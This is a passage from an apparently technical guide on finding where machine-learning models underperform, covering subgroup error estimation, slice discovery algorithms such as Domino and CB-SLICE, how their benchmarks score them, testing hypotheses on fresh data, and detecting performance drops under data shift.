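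Running fewer tests also limits false alarms. Comparing every pair of 625 groups would take 195,000 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with people who differ from it on every attribute, which takes one test per group. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. Users can also set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine.

A statistically significant difference in accuracy between groups may reflect the mix of cases in each group rather than a fault in the model. In one example with skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. The model's AUC, which doesn't depend on how common malignant lesions are, did not differ significantly between the groups.

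### Pooling related groups

A group with five images provides little evidence by itself, but similar groups can help. One simple way to use them, called empirical Bayes, is to move each group's measured error rate towards the average of all groups:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

Here n is the number of images in the group, s² is the variance of a single result, and τ describes how much the true error rates differ between groups. Suppose the average error rate is 20%, which gives s² = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the true rates typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points, which gives τ = 0.1. If the model fails on 3 of 5 images in a group, w is 0.24 and the estimate is about 30%, instead of the observed 60%. If it fails on 300 of 500, w is 0.97 and the estimate is 59%.

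Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression also uses what the groups have in common. For a pedestrian detector, the estimated error rate for partly hidden pedestrians on rainy nights would be a baseline plus separate effects for night, rain and occlusion, plus an adjustment for that particular combination. The other night images help to estimate the effect of night, and so on. The method chooses the effects that minimise

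sum over groups of (estimated rate − measured rate)² / variance of measured rate + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the effects.

Dividing by the variance gives large groups more weight. The second term discourages effects that the data don't support. If λ is 0, every group keeps its measured rate, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same average. The analyst chooses the value in between that best predicts data left out of the calculation.

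On the diabetes data, structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer patients. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate overall, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for it. The intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

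Pooling can't make up for a severe lack of data. Even with pooling, Herlihy and colleagues could not tell whether the share of high-risk patients the model missed differed between groups, because the intervals were too wide. Pooling can also hide a failure that occurs in only one small group. If the true error rate in the group of five images was 60%, the pooled estimate of 30% would understate it by half.

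## Grouping errors by algorithm

A slice discovery method groups examples on which a model does badly, without using a list of dimensions. It looks for conditions that nobody thought to label, which comparing error rates between labelled factors can't reveal. The method needs a trained model and a set of labelled examples, usually ones the model didn't train on, because a neural network may make almost no mistakes on its training data. A person then works out what each group's examples have in common, sometimes using a description from the algorithm.

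Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require a slice S to satisfy

average loss in S > average loss on all the data + ε,

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and ε is a margin that the user chooses. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the average loss is just the error rate. The pedestrian detector's error rate was 25% at night and 7% overall, so night-time images would qualify with a margin of 10 points.

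The slice must also be as coherent as possible, meaning its members share something a person can recognise. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified images has an error rate of 100%.

Other papers compare the slice with the rest of the data instead of the average. The two gaps are related by

slice − average = (1 − slice's share of the data) × (slice − rest).

If night images make up 10% of the data and their error rate is 20 points above that of the day images, it is 18 points above the average. If they made up 40%, the same error rate would be only 12 points above the average, because the additional night images would raise the average. Requiring a slice's error rate to exceed the average by a fixed margin can therefore exclude a large slice.

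### Searching for clusters

Most methods start from an embedding, which represents each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together. The last hidden layer of a neural network provides one. If the model fails on a particular kind of input, those failures may form a cluster in the embedding.

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), divides each class into clusters and then retrains the model using the clusters as groups, which improves performance on the clusters where the model was weak. Because it clusters each class separately, it can't group examples from different classes that share the same problem.

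d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched the whole embedding for one region with a high loss. Each example gets the weight

weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0),

and the algorithm chooses the centre and τ, which controls the width, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The total weight must reach a minimum, or the best region would contain only the single worst example. d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

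On a sample of 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish. The model had learned to judge sentiment only from English sentences, and it consistently classified these reviews as negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, so someone reading the worst errors one by one would have found mostly labelling mistakes instead. Developers can also use slices for systems built on language models, and *CASPER* (2026) ranks slices to decide what to retest after a change.

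Yu and colleagues put coherence into the objective itself. Their algorithm, MCSD, links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights to maximise

sum over examples of (w × loss) + λ × sum over linked pairs of (w × w′),

where w and w′ are the weights of the two linked examples, and the total weight has an upper limit. A larger λ favours groups whose members are neighbours of one another. MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for tasks other than classification.

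In a test on driving scenes, MCSD found a slice of pedestrian images and a slice of traffic-light images. The samples that Yu and colleagues inspected from both slices showed night scenes, although the algorithm had no time-of-day labels. The detector's average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 53.8% on the pedestrian slice and 71.4% overall. Images chosen only for their high loss showed hardly any common pattern.

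### Adding descriptions

A person still has to look through these clusters and guess what connects the examples. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) introduced a method that also suggests a phrase to describe each cluster.

Domino first places images and text in the same embedding space, so that a picture lies close to words that describe it. It uses CLIP for ordinary photographs. For chest X-rays and for EEGs, which record electrical activity in the brain, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar embeddings on the data and the doctors' reports.

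Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several clusters. A cluster has its own position and spread in the embedding, its own mix of true labels, and its own mix of predictions. The likelihood of an example with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ is

sum over clusters j of P(j) × P(z|j) × P(y|j)^γ × P(ŷ|j)^γ,

and the algorithm adjusts the clusters to make the whole dataset as likely as possible. If γ is 0, this is ordinary clustering by similarity. A large γ pulls together examples with the same kind of error even if they look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and recommend lowering it when the slices seem incoherent.

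Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps the ones in which the labels and predictions differ most. Suppose 90% of the images in a cluster of night scenes contain a pedestrian, but the model reports one in only 30%. The difference is |0.3 − 0.9| + |0.7 − 0.1| = 1.2. It would be 0 if the cluster had equal numbers of missed pedestrians and false alarms, because the two would cancel out. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each cluster mostly with examples that have the same label and prediction.

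To describe a cluster, Domino chooses the phrase with the highest value of

phrase embedding · (average of the cluster − average of its most common class),

where the dot stands for the dot product, a measure of how well two embeddings align. Subtracting the class average removes what the whole class has in common. Otherwise the best phrase for a cluster of misclassified birds might simply be "bird". For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

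Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a trained model, each with at least one planted slice on which the model did badly. They planted the slices in three ways:

- **Rare slices.** They made one subclass only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices.** They selected the data so that the label went together with some other attribute, such as birds with sky. A model that relies on the sky will then fail on skies without birds.
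- **Noisy label slices.** They gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

Domino accurately identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. According to the abstract, it also gave the exact name in 35% of cases. The detailed naming results cover only ordinary photographs, where the rate was 34.7% for rare slices, 39.0% for noisy labels and 41.0% for correlations. The naming figures count a success whenever the right phrase ranked first, so they don't mean that Domino named nearly every slice it found.

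On correlation slices of photographs, a simple baseline that sorted the images by true label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. If a model has learned to associate sky with birds, most of its false alarms will be skies without birds, so a developer could find the problem by looking through them. But on rare and noisy label slices of photographs, Domino was about twice as precise as the next-best method.

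### Grouping errors by concept

Domino's descriptions come from a separate image-text model, which may detect different features from the model under test. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts which human-readable concepts from a list, such as "black bill" or "lake", are present, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

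CB-SLICE takes the examples that the model misclassified and looks for the concepts with the most influence on the output. For each concept it calculates

score = (1 − p) × D₀ + p × D₁,

where p is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D₀ and D₁ measure how far the predicted label probabilities move when someone sets the concept to absent or present. Konforti and colleagues averaged these scores over the errors in each class and kept the ten highest concepts.

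This calculation doesn't use the concept's true value, and it gives little weight to a concept the model is sure about. Suppose D₀ is 2 and D₁ is 0. If the model is 60% sure the concept is present, the score is 0.8, but if it is 99% sure, the score is 0.02. The filter could therefore drop a concept that the model predicts confidently but wrongly. Still, in a test on bird photographs, clustering on the selected concepts worked better than clustering on all of them.

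The second step clusters the errors by their scores on these concepts. Two extra terms in the objective encourage the members of a cluster to have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, a cluster might contain small birds that the model predicted to be medium-sized.

Finally, CB-SLICE changes each concept in turn and measures how much the probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The cluster's name lists the concepts with the largest effect and whether the model predicted them correctly.

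This last detail can help a developer choose a repair. In one test task, the model had to add two handwritten digits. In one slice, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it needed more varied images of that digit. In another, it recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Konforti and colleagues had coloured the digits red in 90% of the training images with two 1s, and the model failed on the uncoloured pairs. The obvious remedy would be to add more uncoloured pairs of 1s to the training data.

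This method requires a team to train a concept bottleneck model, which may have different weaknesses from the model it plans to deploy. In a task of telling cats from dogs, an ordinary network correctly classified 68% of outdoor cats, compared with 38% for a concept model trained on the same data. If the concept model does poorly on a slice, the model to be deployed might too, but the team would have to check.

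### Starting from written hypotheses

Clusters of whole images are less useful for object detection, because a detector may miss one bicycle in a street scene and find five others. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses individual objects. It also reverses the usual order by describing possible slices first and then checking whether the model fails on them.

A language model lists hypotheses about what might make the task difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. The method adds more hypotheses based on captions of images in the dataset. For each object, a vision-language model answers whether a hypothesis applies, and the method converts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. The method keeps the hypothesis if the detector's errors become more common as the score rises.

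The main version of this check takes the steepest rise over many small sets of objects, some with as few as five members, so chance alone could easily produce a steep rise somewhere. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test, which performed about as well and stayed stable when they corrected for multiple comparisons.

For the detection benchmark, three researchers defined 21 slices from the errors of several models, and annotators marked the objects that belonged to each one. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD scored 62% with only the language model's own hypotheses and 21% with only those based on captions. Most of its performance therefore came from the language model's own list of likely difficulties, which is similar to the list experts write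 in expert elicitation.

The benchmark was also simpler than real data. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined slices, so no unexplained errors remained to interfere with the algorithm's results. This also meant that the algorithm could not get credit for discovering a new problem.

### What the scores measure

Precision at 10 is the most common score for these methods. For each planted slice, the evaluator looks at the ten most confident members of every discovered slice and picks the discovered slice with the most of those ten in the planted slice. If eight of the ten are in the planted slice, the precision is 0.8. The final score is the average precision over the planted slices.

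The table shows this score for two datasets that Konforti and colleagues used. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most landbirds in the training data appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so the planted slices are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In MetaShift, the planted slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. All the methods analysed the same concept model, whose two parts Konforti and colleagues had trained jointly. The last row is a simple comparison calculated from the group sizes and accuracies in their paper.

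| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Random errors from each true class | about 0.53 | about 0.72 |

The 0.53 in the last row is the average of two proportions. The model misclassified about 30 of the 155 landbirds on water and about 8 of the 2,722 on land, so 79% of the misclassified landbirds were on water. Only about 28% of the misclassified waterbirds were on land. A developer who sorted the errors by true class and picked ten at random from each class would do almost as well as Domino on Waterbirds, and far better than GEORGE or Spotlight.

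CB-SLICE is clearly better than this simple approach, but its lead over the other methods probably has several causes. It receives only the errors, while the other methods have to separate them from thousands of correct predictions. Konforti and colleagues think this likely explains the advantage. They also added the Waterbirds backgrounds to the algorithm's list of concepts, so the list already included the planted condition.

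The number of clusters also affects the score, because only the best match counts. CB-SLICE formed ten clusters on each dataset, while Domino formed four on Waterbirds and five on MetaShift. If an algorithm filled its clusters at random from a pool in which half the images belonged to the planted slice, the best of four clusters would have an average precision of 0.66, and the best of ten would have 0.74.

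Scores from different papers are not comparable. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Domino has a precision of 1.00 on Waterbirds. One likely reason this differs from Konforti and colleagues' result is that they rebuilt the validation set to make the planted slices as rare as in training, whereas the official validation set is balanced. The ranking of methods also varies between papers. PlaneSpot, which reduces the embedding to two dimensions before clustering, did best in the paper that introduced it and worst in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

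Precision at 10 also does not measure how much of a slice the method found. Ten landbirds on water are enough for a perfect score, although they make up only 6% of that group. Zhang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that slices have no natural level of detail. An algorithm may return "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" when the planted slice is "zebras", and a strict measure of recall would penalise it.

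Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this difficulty by letting several discovered groups jointly match one planted slice. They kept the groups that lay mostly inside the slice and counted it as found if those groups together covered enough of it. The table shows the average share of planted slices that each method found, first in simple synthetic images and then in photographs, where the thresholds were more lenient.

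| Method | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even the best method missed about half the planted slices in photographs. Results were generally worse when a model had more than one planted slice, or when the slice was more specific, such as elephants with people instead of all zebras. In the synthetic images, the algorithms often merged several planted slices into one group. Real models probably have many weaknesses at once, so tests with a single planted slice likely overestimate how well the algorithms would work on them.

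Plumb and colleagues planted the slices by mislabelling training images, and they acknowledge that naturally occurring failures may behave differently. Planted benchmarks can also underestimate a method because, as Yu and colleagues point out, an algorithm gets no credit for finding a real pattern that the existing annotations don't describe. Eyuboglu and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their tests by simulating models whose other errors were random.

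Researchers mostly judge unplanted slices by eye. Konforti and colleagues showed two images from each example slice, along with the concepts CB-SLICE selected. People can easily find something in common between two images, so this is weak evidence that the slice is real. Checking whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice requires separate tests.

### Groups that contain only errors

If an algorithm selects only mistakes, its output can't show how often the model succeeds under the same condition. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. An algorithm that returned only the other 10% would give the impression that the model always fails on such images.

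The concept model classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't explain the failures. It was still a major influence, because the error rate was about 19% on water and only 0.3% on land. The background is therefore a useful dimension to test, but developers need to examine other factors to explain individual errors.

CB-SLICE suggested the bird's size as another factor. In one slice of misclassified landbirds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds, as were nearly all of those pictured by a lake. Misjudging a landbird's size when it is pictured by a lake could plausibly make the model more likely to predict "waterbird". Comparing landbirds of different apparent sizes on the same background, including those the model classified correctly, could test this explanation.

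### Failures that clustering misses

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, because a model may fail on slices that the algorithm doesn't find. Even the best clustering can't find some failures.

If the test set has no images of snow, there are no errors on snow to group. Very small groups are also hard to isolate. The hypothetical pedestrian test set in the earlier audit had 2,000 images, of which 25 showed rainy nights. With the 2% minimum that d'Eon and colleagues used, a Spotlight region would have to include at least 40 images, so it could not isolate the rainy nights even if the detector failed on all of them.

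GH-ESD has a partial advantage here because a language model can suggest snow even if the dataset contains none, but the method can't test the idea. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the dataset had too few cars hidden behind trees to support a conclusion. A team could still use such untested hypotheses to decide which images to collect.

The embedding must also represent the condition. Eyuboglu and colleagues expect CLIP to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly. In Plumb and colleagues' synthetic tests, every method had more trouble with slices that depended on an object's position in the image. Differences in video compression, which may matter for deepfake detectors, could be similarly hard to find if the embedding mainly reflects what a picture shows.

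Using the model's own embedding doesn't always work well. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests of trained classifiers on ordinary photographs, it was nearly 15 points less precise than using CLIP. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, presumably because a model that relies on the sky to recognise birds has to represent the sky. A model that fails because it can't distinguish two conditions may place them in the same part of its embedding, where clustering won't separate them.

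Methods that use words are also limited by the words available to them. Domino can find a cluster without having the right phrase for it, but it will then attach the closest phrase available. CB-SLICE uses its concepts to form clusters as well as to name them. If the Waterbirds list had contained no backgrounds, CB-SLICE could still have grouped the misclassified landbirds by size or bill colour, and a developer might have collected more pictures of small birds without learning that most of the errors were on images with water backgrounds.

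## Naming an error pattern and testing the name

A developer who looks through a group of missed pedestrians may notice that most of the images are dark and conclude that the detector fails on images taken at night. Studying the group more closely can confirm that its images show night scenes, but not that the detector does worse on night images overall. That claim is mostly about images outside the group, including those the detector got right. To test it, the developer needs other night images, preferably ones that played no part in suggesting it.

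### Snow in a group of errors

For example, a car detector might make errors on 8% of its test images. A slice discovery method returns a group of 40 errors, 36 of which show snow, so "the model fails in snow" seems a good name for the group. The developer searches the whole test set and finds 600 snow images, 48 of which (8%) are errors.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that shows snow | 36 / 40 | 90% |
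| Error rate on snow images | 48 / 600 | 8% |
| Error rate on all images | given | 8% |

The group looked convincing because the algorithm had picked out 36 of the 48 snow errors and left out the 552 snow images that the model handled correctly. Snow is as common among the errors as among all the images, so it is not the dimension that affects performance, and collecting more snow images would probably waste money.

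The 36 errors may still share a feature narrower than snow. If 60 of the snow images show half-buried cars, and 30 of the 48 errors are among them, the error rate is 50% for half-buried cars and 3% for the other snow images (18 of 540). "Half-buried cars" would then be a better hypothesis than "snow".

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case. An expert testing the paper's slice discovery tool noticed snow in some of a car detector's images. They searched the tool's error descriptions for cars in snow and adjusted the cut-off to include 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. In the tool's results, the detector found only 27% of the cars in this slice, compared with 78% in the whole validation set. The expert concluded that snow-covered cars, branches and low visibility could affect performance.

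That may be true, but the 27% is poor evidence for it. The figure implies that the slice had only three correct detections, and the tool added a correct detection only if it was close to one of the errors in the embedding. The tool could therefore have left out cars that the detector easily found in snow.

### How often people's hypotheses are correct

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct hypotheses. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether people could find a description that fitted the images. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The model detected everyday objects in photographs, and the study used five: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

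For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices, and the researchers made four groups of randomly chosen errors as a baseline. This gave 60 groups in total. Each participant saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing their sources. Three participants saw each group.

The participants saw 20 images from a group, with the errors outlined in red. They described one kind of image they thought the model did worse on, marked the images that matched, and rated how hard the description was to write. This produced 180 hypotheses.

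To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank giraffe photographs by their similarity to the phrase. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the phrase under written rules. For example, a photograph of a giraffe eating with nobody in the picture didn't count. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical images of the same object. They dropped 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

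| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Approximate 95% interval | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 60% to 86% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 34% to 64% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 22% to 48% | 8.8 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even random errors led to a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, so a few correct names don't show that an algorithm is useful. PlaneSpot had found more planted slices than Domino in the tests by Plumb and colleagues, but that advantage didn't carry over to people's hypotheses.

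Coherent slices often led to false hypotheses. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may select the failures from a category that the model usually handles well, as in the snow example. Scores that measure how homogeneous a slice is, such as the one Konforti and colleagues prefer, can't detect this problem.

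People also interpret the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, including one where they all wrote that the model did worse on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. Such disagreement can be useful if a team tests each description as a separate hypothesis.

Fifteen participants are enough to show that people can form false hypotheses from coherent slices, but too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere. The intervals in the table treat the hypotheses as independent, although each participant wrote 12 and each group received three, so the real uncertainty is larger. The correlation between coherence and correctness was 0.06, but with about 85 hypotheses the true value could plausibly be from −0.15 to 0.27. The participants were students looking at familiar objects,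 and a radiologist might interpret a slice of X-rays more accurately.

The share of correct hypotheses also depended on how the researchers checked them. CLIP tends to select clear, typical views, so the model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 typical images but only 58% in the whole test set. When the researchers compared the matching images with all images of the object instead, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%. A different way of retrieving the matching images raised it to 68%. Domino ranked first and the random errors last under all three methods.

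Later user studies have mostly collected opinions. Yan and colleagues asked six experts to try and rate their tool, and *CLEAR* (2025) gave 12 participants a questionnaire about the usefulness of an error-analysis tool. Such ratings can't show whether the users' conclusions were correct. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that slice discovery still has no standard evaluation process, and no later study appears to have repeated Johnson and colleagues' check with more people.

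### Finding every example that fits

The developer in the snow example needed to find all 600 snow images, which can take a lot of work. Annotators spent 1,500 person-hours on the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, matching objects to 42 written hypotheses and correcting the objects' outlines.

Keyword searches are easy to run but miss many examples. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

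Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to decide whether each text meets a written criterion. The user enters a word or phrase, which SemSlicer turns into a yes-or-no question. A strong model can improve the question and label a few examples, and the user can edit the wording. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every text in the dataset, whether or not the classifier labeled that text correctly.

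Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of selected texts that belong to the slice, and recall is the share of the slice that the tool selected. The average F1 was 75.9% when a person helped with the wording and 71.6% for the best fully automatic version. Selecting one slice from 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. These figures are for models available in early 2024.

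Accuracy varied widely and was worst on a dataset of online comments, partly because the human labels were incomplete. Yang and colleagues looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently selected by mistake and judged that 24 were correct selections.

The selections were still good enough to find weak slices. Yang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference between two proportions is to arise by chance. With the correct labels, models did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 slices. The best automatic version of SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

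Including some texts that don't belong in a slice usually makes the difference in error rate look smaller without hiding it. If the error rate is 30% in the slice and 10% elsewhere, and a quarter of the selected texts don't belong, the measured rate will be about 25% (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%). Leaving out texts that do belong can be a bigger problem, because if the language model misses the same indirect references that the classifier gets wrong, the slice will look easier than it is.

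The developer should also read examples that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show users evidence against their hypotheses to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Using a language model to test the hypotheses doesn't remove this risk. In the rule-discovery games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), confirmation bias was associated with failure when language models tested their own hypotheses.

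Looking at a full slice can also change the hypothesis. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised the relevant texts were those about power imbalances, and Yang and colleagues ran the tool again with a new criterion.

### Using fresh data

A hypothesis formed by looking at errors will usually fit those errors better than new ones. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS to deal with this.

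1. Auditors list yes-or-no properties of the examples, such as whether a question is long, before looking at the errors they will analyse.
2. They divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. In the discovery set, they compare the error rates of examples with and without each property. They also shuffle the yes-or-no labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce.
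4. They select the properties whose differences exceed a threshold based on the shuffled labels.
5. They report a selected property only if its difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions that required a language model to look up codes in linked tables. Error rates for long and short chains of lookups differed by 67 points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five involved long chains and probably reflect the same weakness.

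JANUS confirmed no patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the model had no systematic weaknesses on those benchmarks. In simulations of the 150-question test, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 10 points only about 4% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

A team that tests a single hypothesis chosen in advance needs less data. If the overall error rate is 8%, about 110 new images of snow would give an 80% chance of detecting an error rate of 16% in snow. Detecting a rate of 10% would take about 1,500 images. The 600 snow images in the earlier example included the 36 errors that had suggested the hypothesis, so they were not all new. Including those errors would tend to make snow look more harmful than it is, so finding no difference is still evidence against the hypothesis.

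### Isolating the named condition

Even a comparison that uses every snow image can be misleading if those images differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the overall error rate of 8% could come from 4% by day and 24% at night, with a fifth of the images taken at night. If all 600 snow images were taken by day, their 8% error rate would be twice the daytime average, and snow might matter after all.

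The developer can reduce this problem by comparing each snow image with a snow-free one that matches it on time of day, road type and car size. Matching only works for conditions that someone has recorded or can label.

Another option is to add snow to an existing image and run the model on both versions. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses AI image editors to change one named concept at a time. Other models mark the region that should change, and the method requires enough change inside that region and very little outside it. This check matters because text-prompted editors often alter unrelated features too, as *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found with faces and brain scans.

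Snow is a difficult case for this check because it can affect the whole image, leaving no region outside it to compare. The editor might also darken the sky or blur distant cars when adding it. As a control, the developer could have the editor redraw the same images without adding snow. If the detector still misses just as many cars, the editing rather than the snow is probably causing the errors.

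A complementary test keeps the suspected cause and changes everything else. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. For example, if an agent calculates a result from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the result in a different format. If the agent again fails to save the file, the spreadsheet did not cause the error.

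Huang and colleagues tested 94 explanations of failures on at least three new tasks each. For 20 explanations, the same error recurred in at least two-thirds of the tasks. For 26 it recurred in a smaller share, and for 48 it did not recur at all. Some of those 48 may still be correct, because three tasks is a small sample. A real weakness that appears in 30% of suitable tasks has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of appearing in none of three.

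## Tracing a performance drop to its source

Once a model is in use, a team can compare the data the model receives with the source data. Statistical tests can easily show that the two differ, but it is harder to find out whether the difference has hurt the model's performance and which part of the difference is responsible.

### Shifts with and without harm

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that classifies small images of tissue as tumour or normal. The images came from five hospitals, three of which used the same scanner. Guan and Zhou treated the images from those three as the source data. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two, measured each batch's distance from the source data, and divided it by the typical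 distance for a random batch of source images.

| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The shift was large at both hospitals by every measure, but the model did much worse at only one of them. At the other, the model did slightly better, even though the shift there was twice as large by one measure. A distance measures how far the images have moved, but not whether they are closer to the boundary between tumour and normal, where the model makes mistakes.

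The model's confidence was a better guide. Guan and Zhou scored it as twice the average distance between the predicted probability of a tumour and 0.5, so a model that always predicted 50% would score 0. The score fell at the fourth hospital and rose at the fifth. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the 40 batches came from only two hospitals. Confidence also can't reveal a pure Y|X shift. If the definition of sepsis changes and the patients don't, a sepsis model makes the same predictions with the same confidence, but more of them are wrong.

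In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in simulations of mobile phone networks. Their neural network estimates how the path between a phone and an antenna distorts a signal. They set several alarms to go off in 5% of time windows under familiar conditions, then changed the conditions. An alarm for unusual activity inside the model (activation drift) went off in 59% of windows with a type of signal path it had not been trained on, although the model's error barely changed. An alarm for unusual inputs went off in only 13% of windows with long signal echoes, where the model did far worse.

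The table shows the results over all conditions. A window counts as harmful if the condition raised the network's squared error to at least 1.5 times its familiar level, and as harmless if the error was at most 1.2 times that level.

| Alarm | Harmful windows flagged | Harmless windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Unusual activity in the network | 58% | 34% |
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |

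Averaging over five windows improved the error alarm, which now flagged 96% of the harmful windows and 8% of the harmless ones. But the other two alarms flagged more of the harmless windows than before (53% and 60%), because more data makes a shift easier to detect whether or not it is harmful.

Phones regularly send pilot signals that the receiver knows in advance. Darabi and colleagues could therefore estimate the error by hiding some pilots from the network, having it predict the distortion, and comparing the prediction with the measured signal. Few other deployments have a built-in source of ground truth like this. The choice of error measure also matters. In one test, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed when the system used squared error to choose between the network and a conventional method, compared with 16% to 17% when it always used the conventional method.

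Where labels are expensive, a team can combine a few true labels with many from another model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the estimate

error = error on unlabelled cases according to the other model + correction,

where the correction is the true error on the labelled cases minus the error that the other model's labels would give for them. Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they imply 13% but the true rate is 18%. The estimate is then 12% + 5% = 17%. The correction removes the bias from poor machine labels, though poor labels still make the estimate less precise.

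The alarm goes off when the average error since deployment is clearly above the source error plus a tolerance that the user chooses. In a test with a question-answering model, the alarm received one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step, and harder questions began at step 200. The average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the true labels. The alarm detects harmful increases in error rather than any change in the data, but it doesn't identify their cause.

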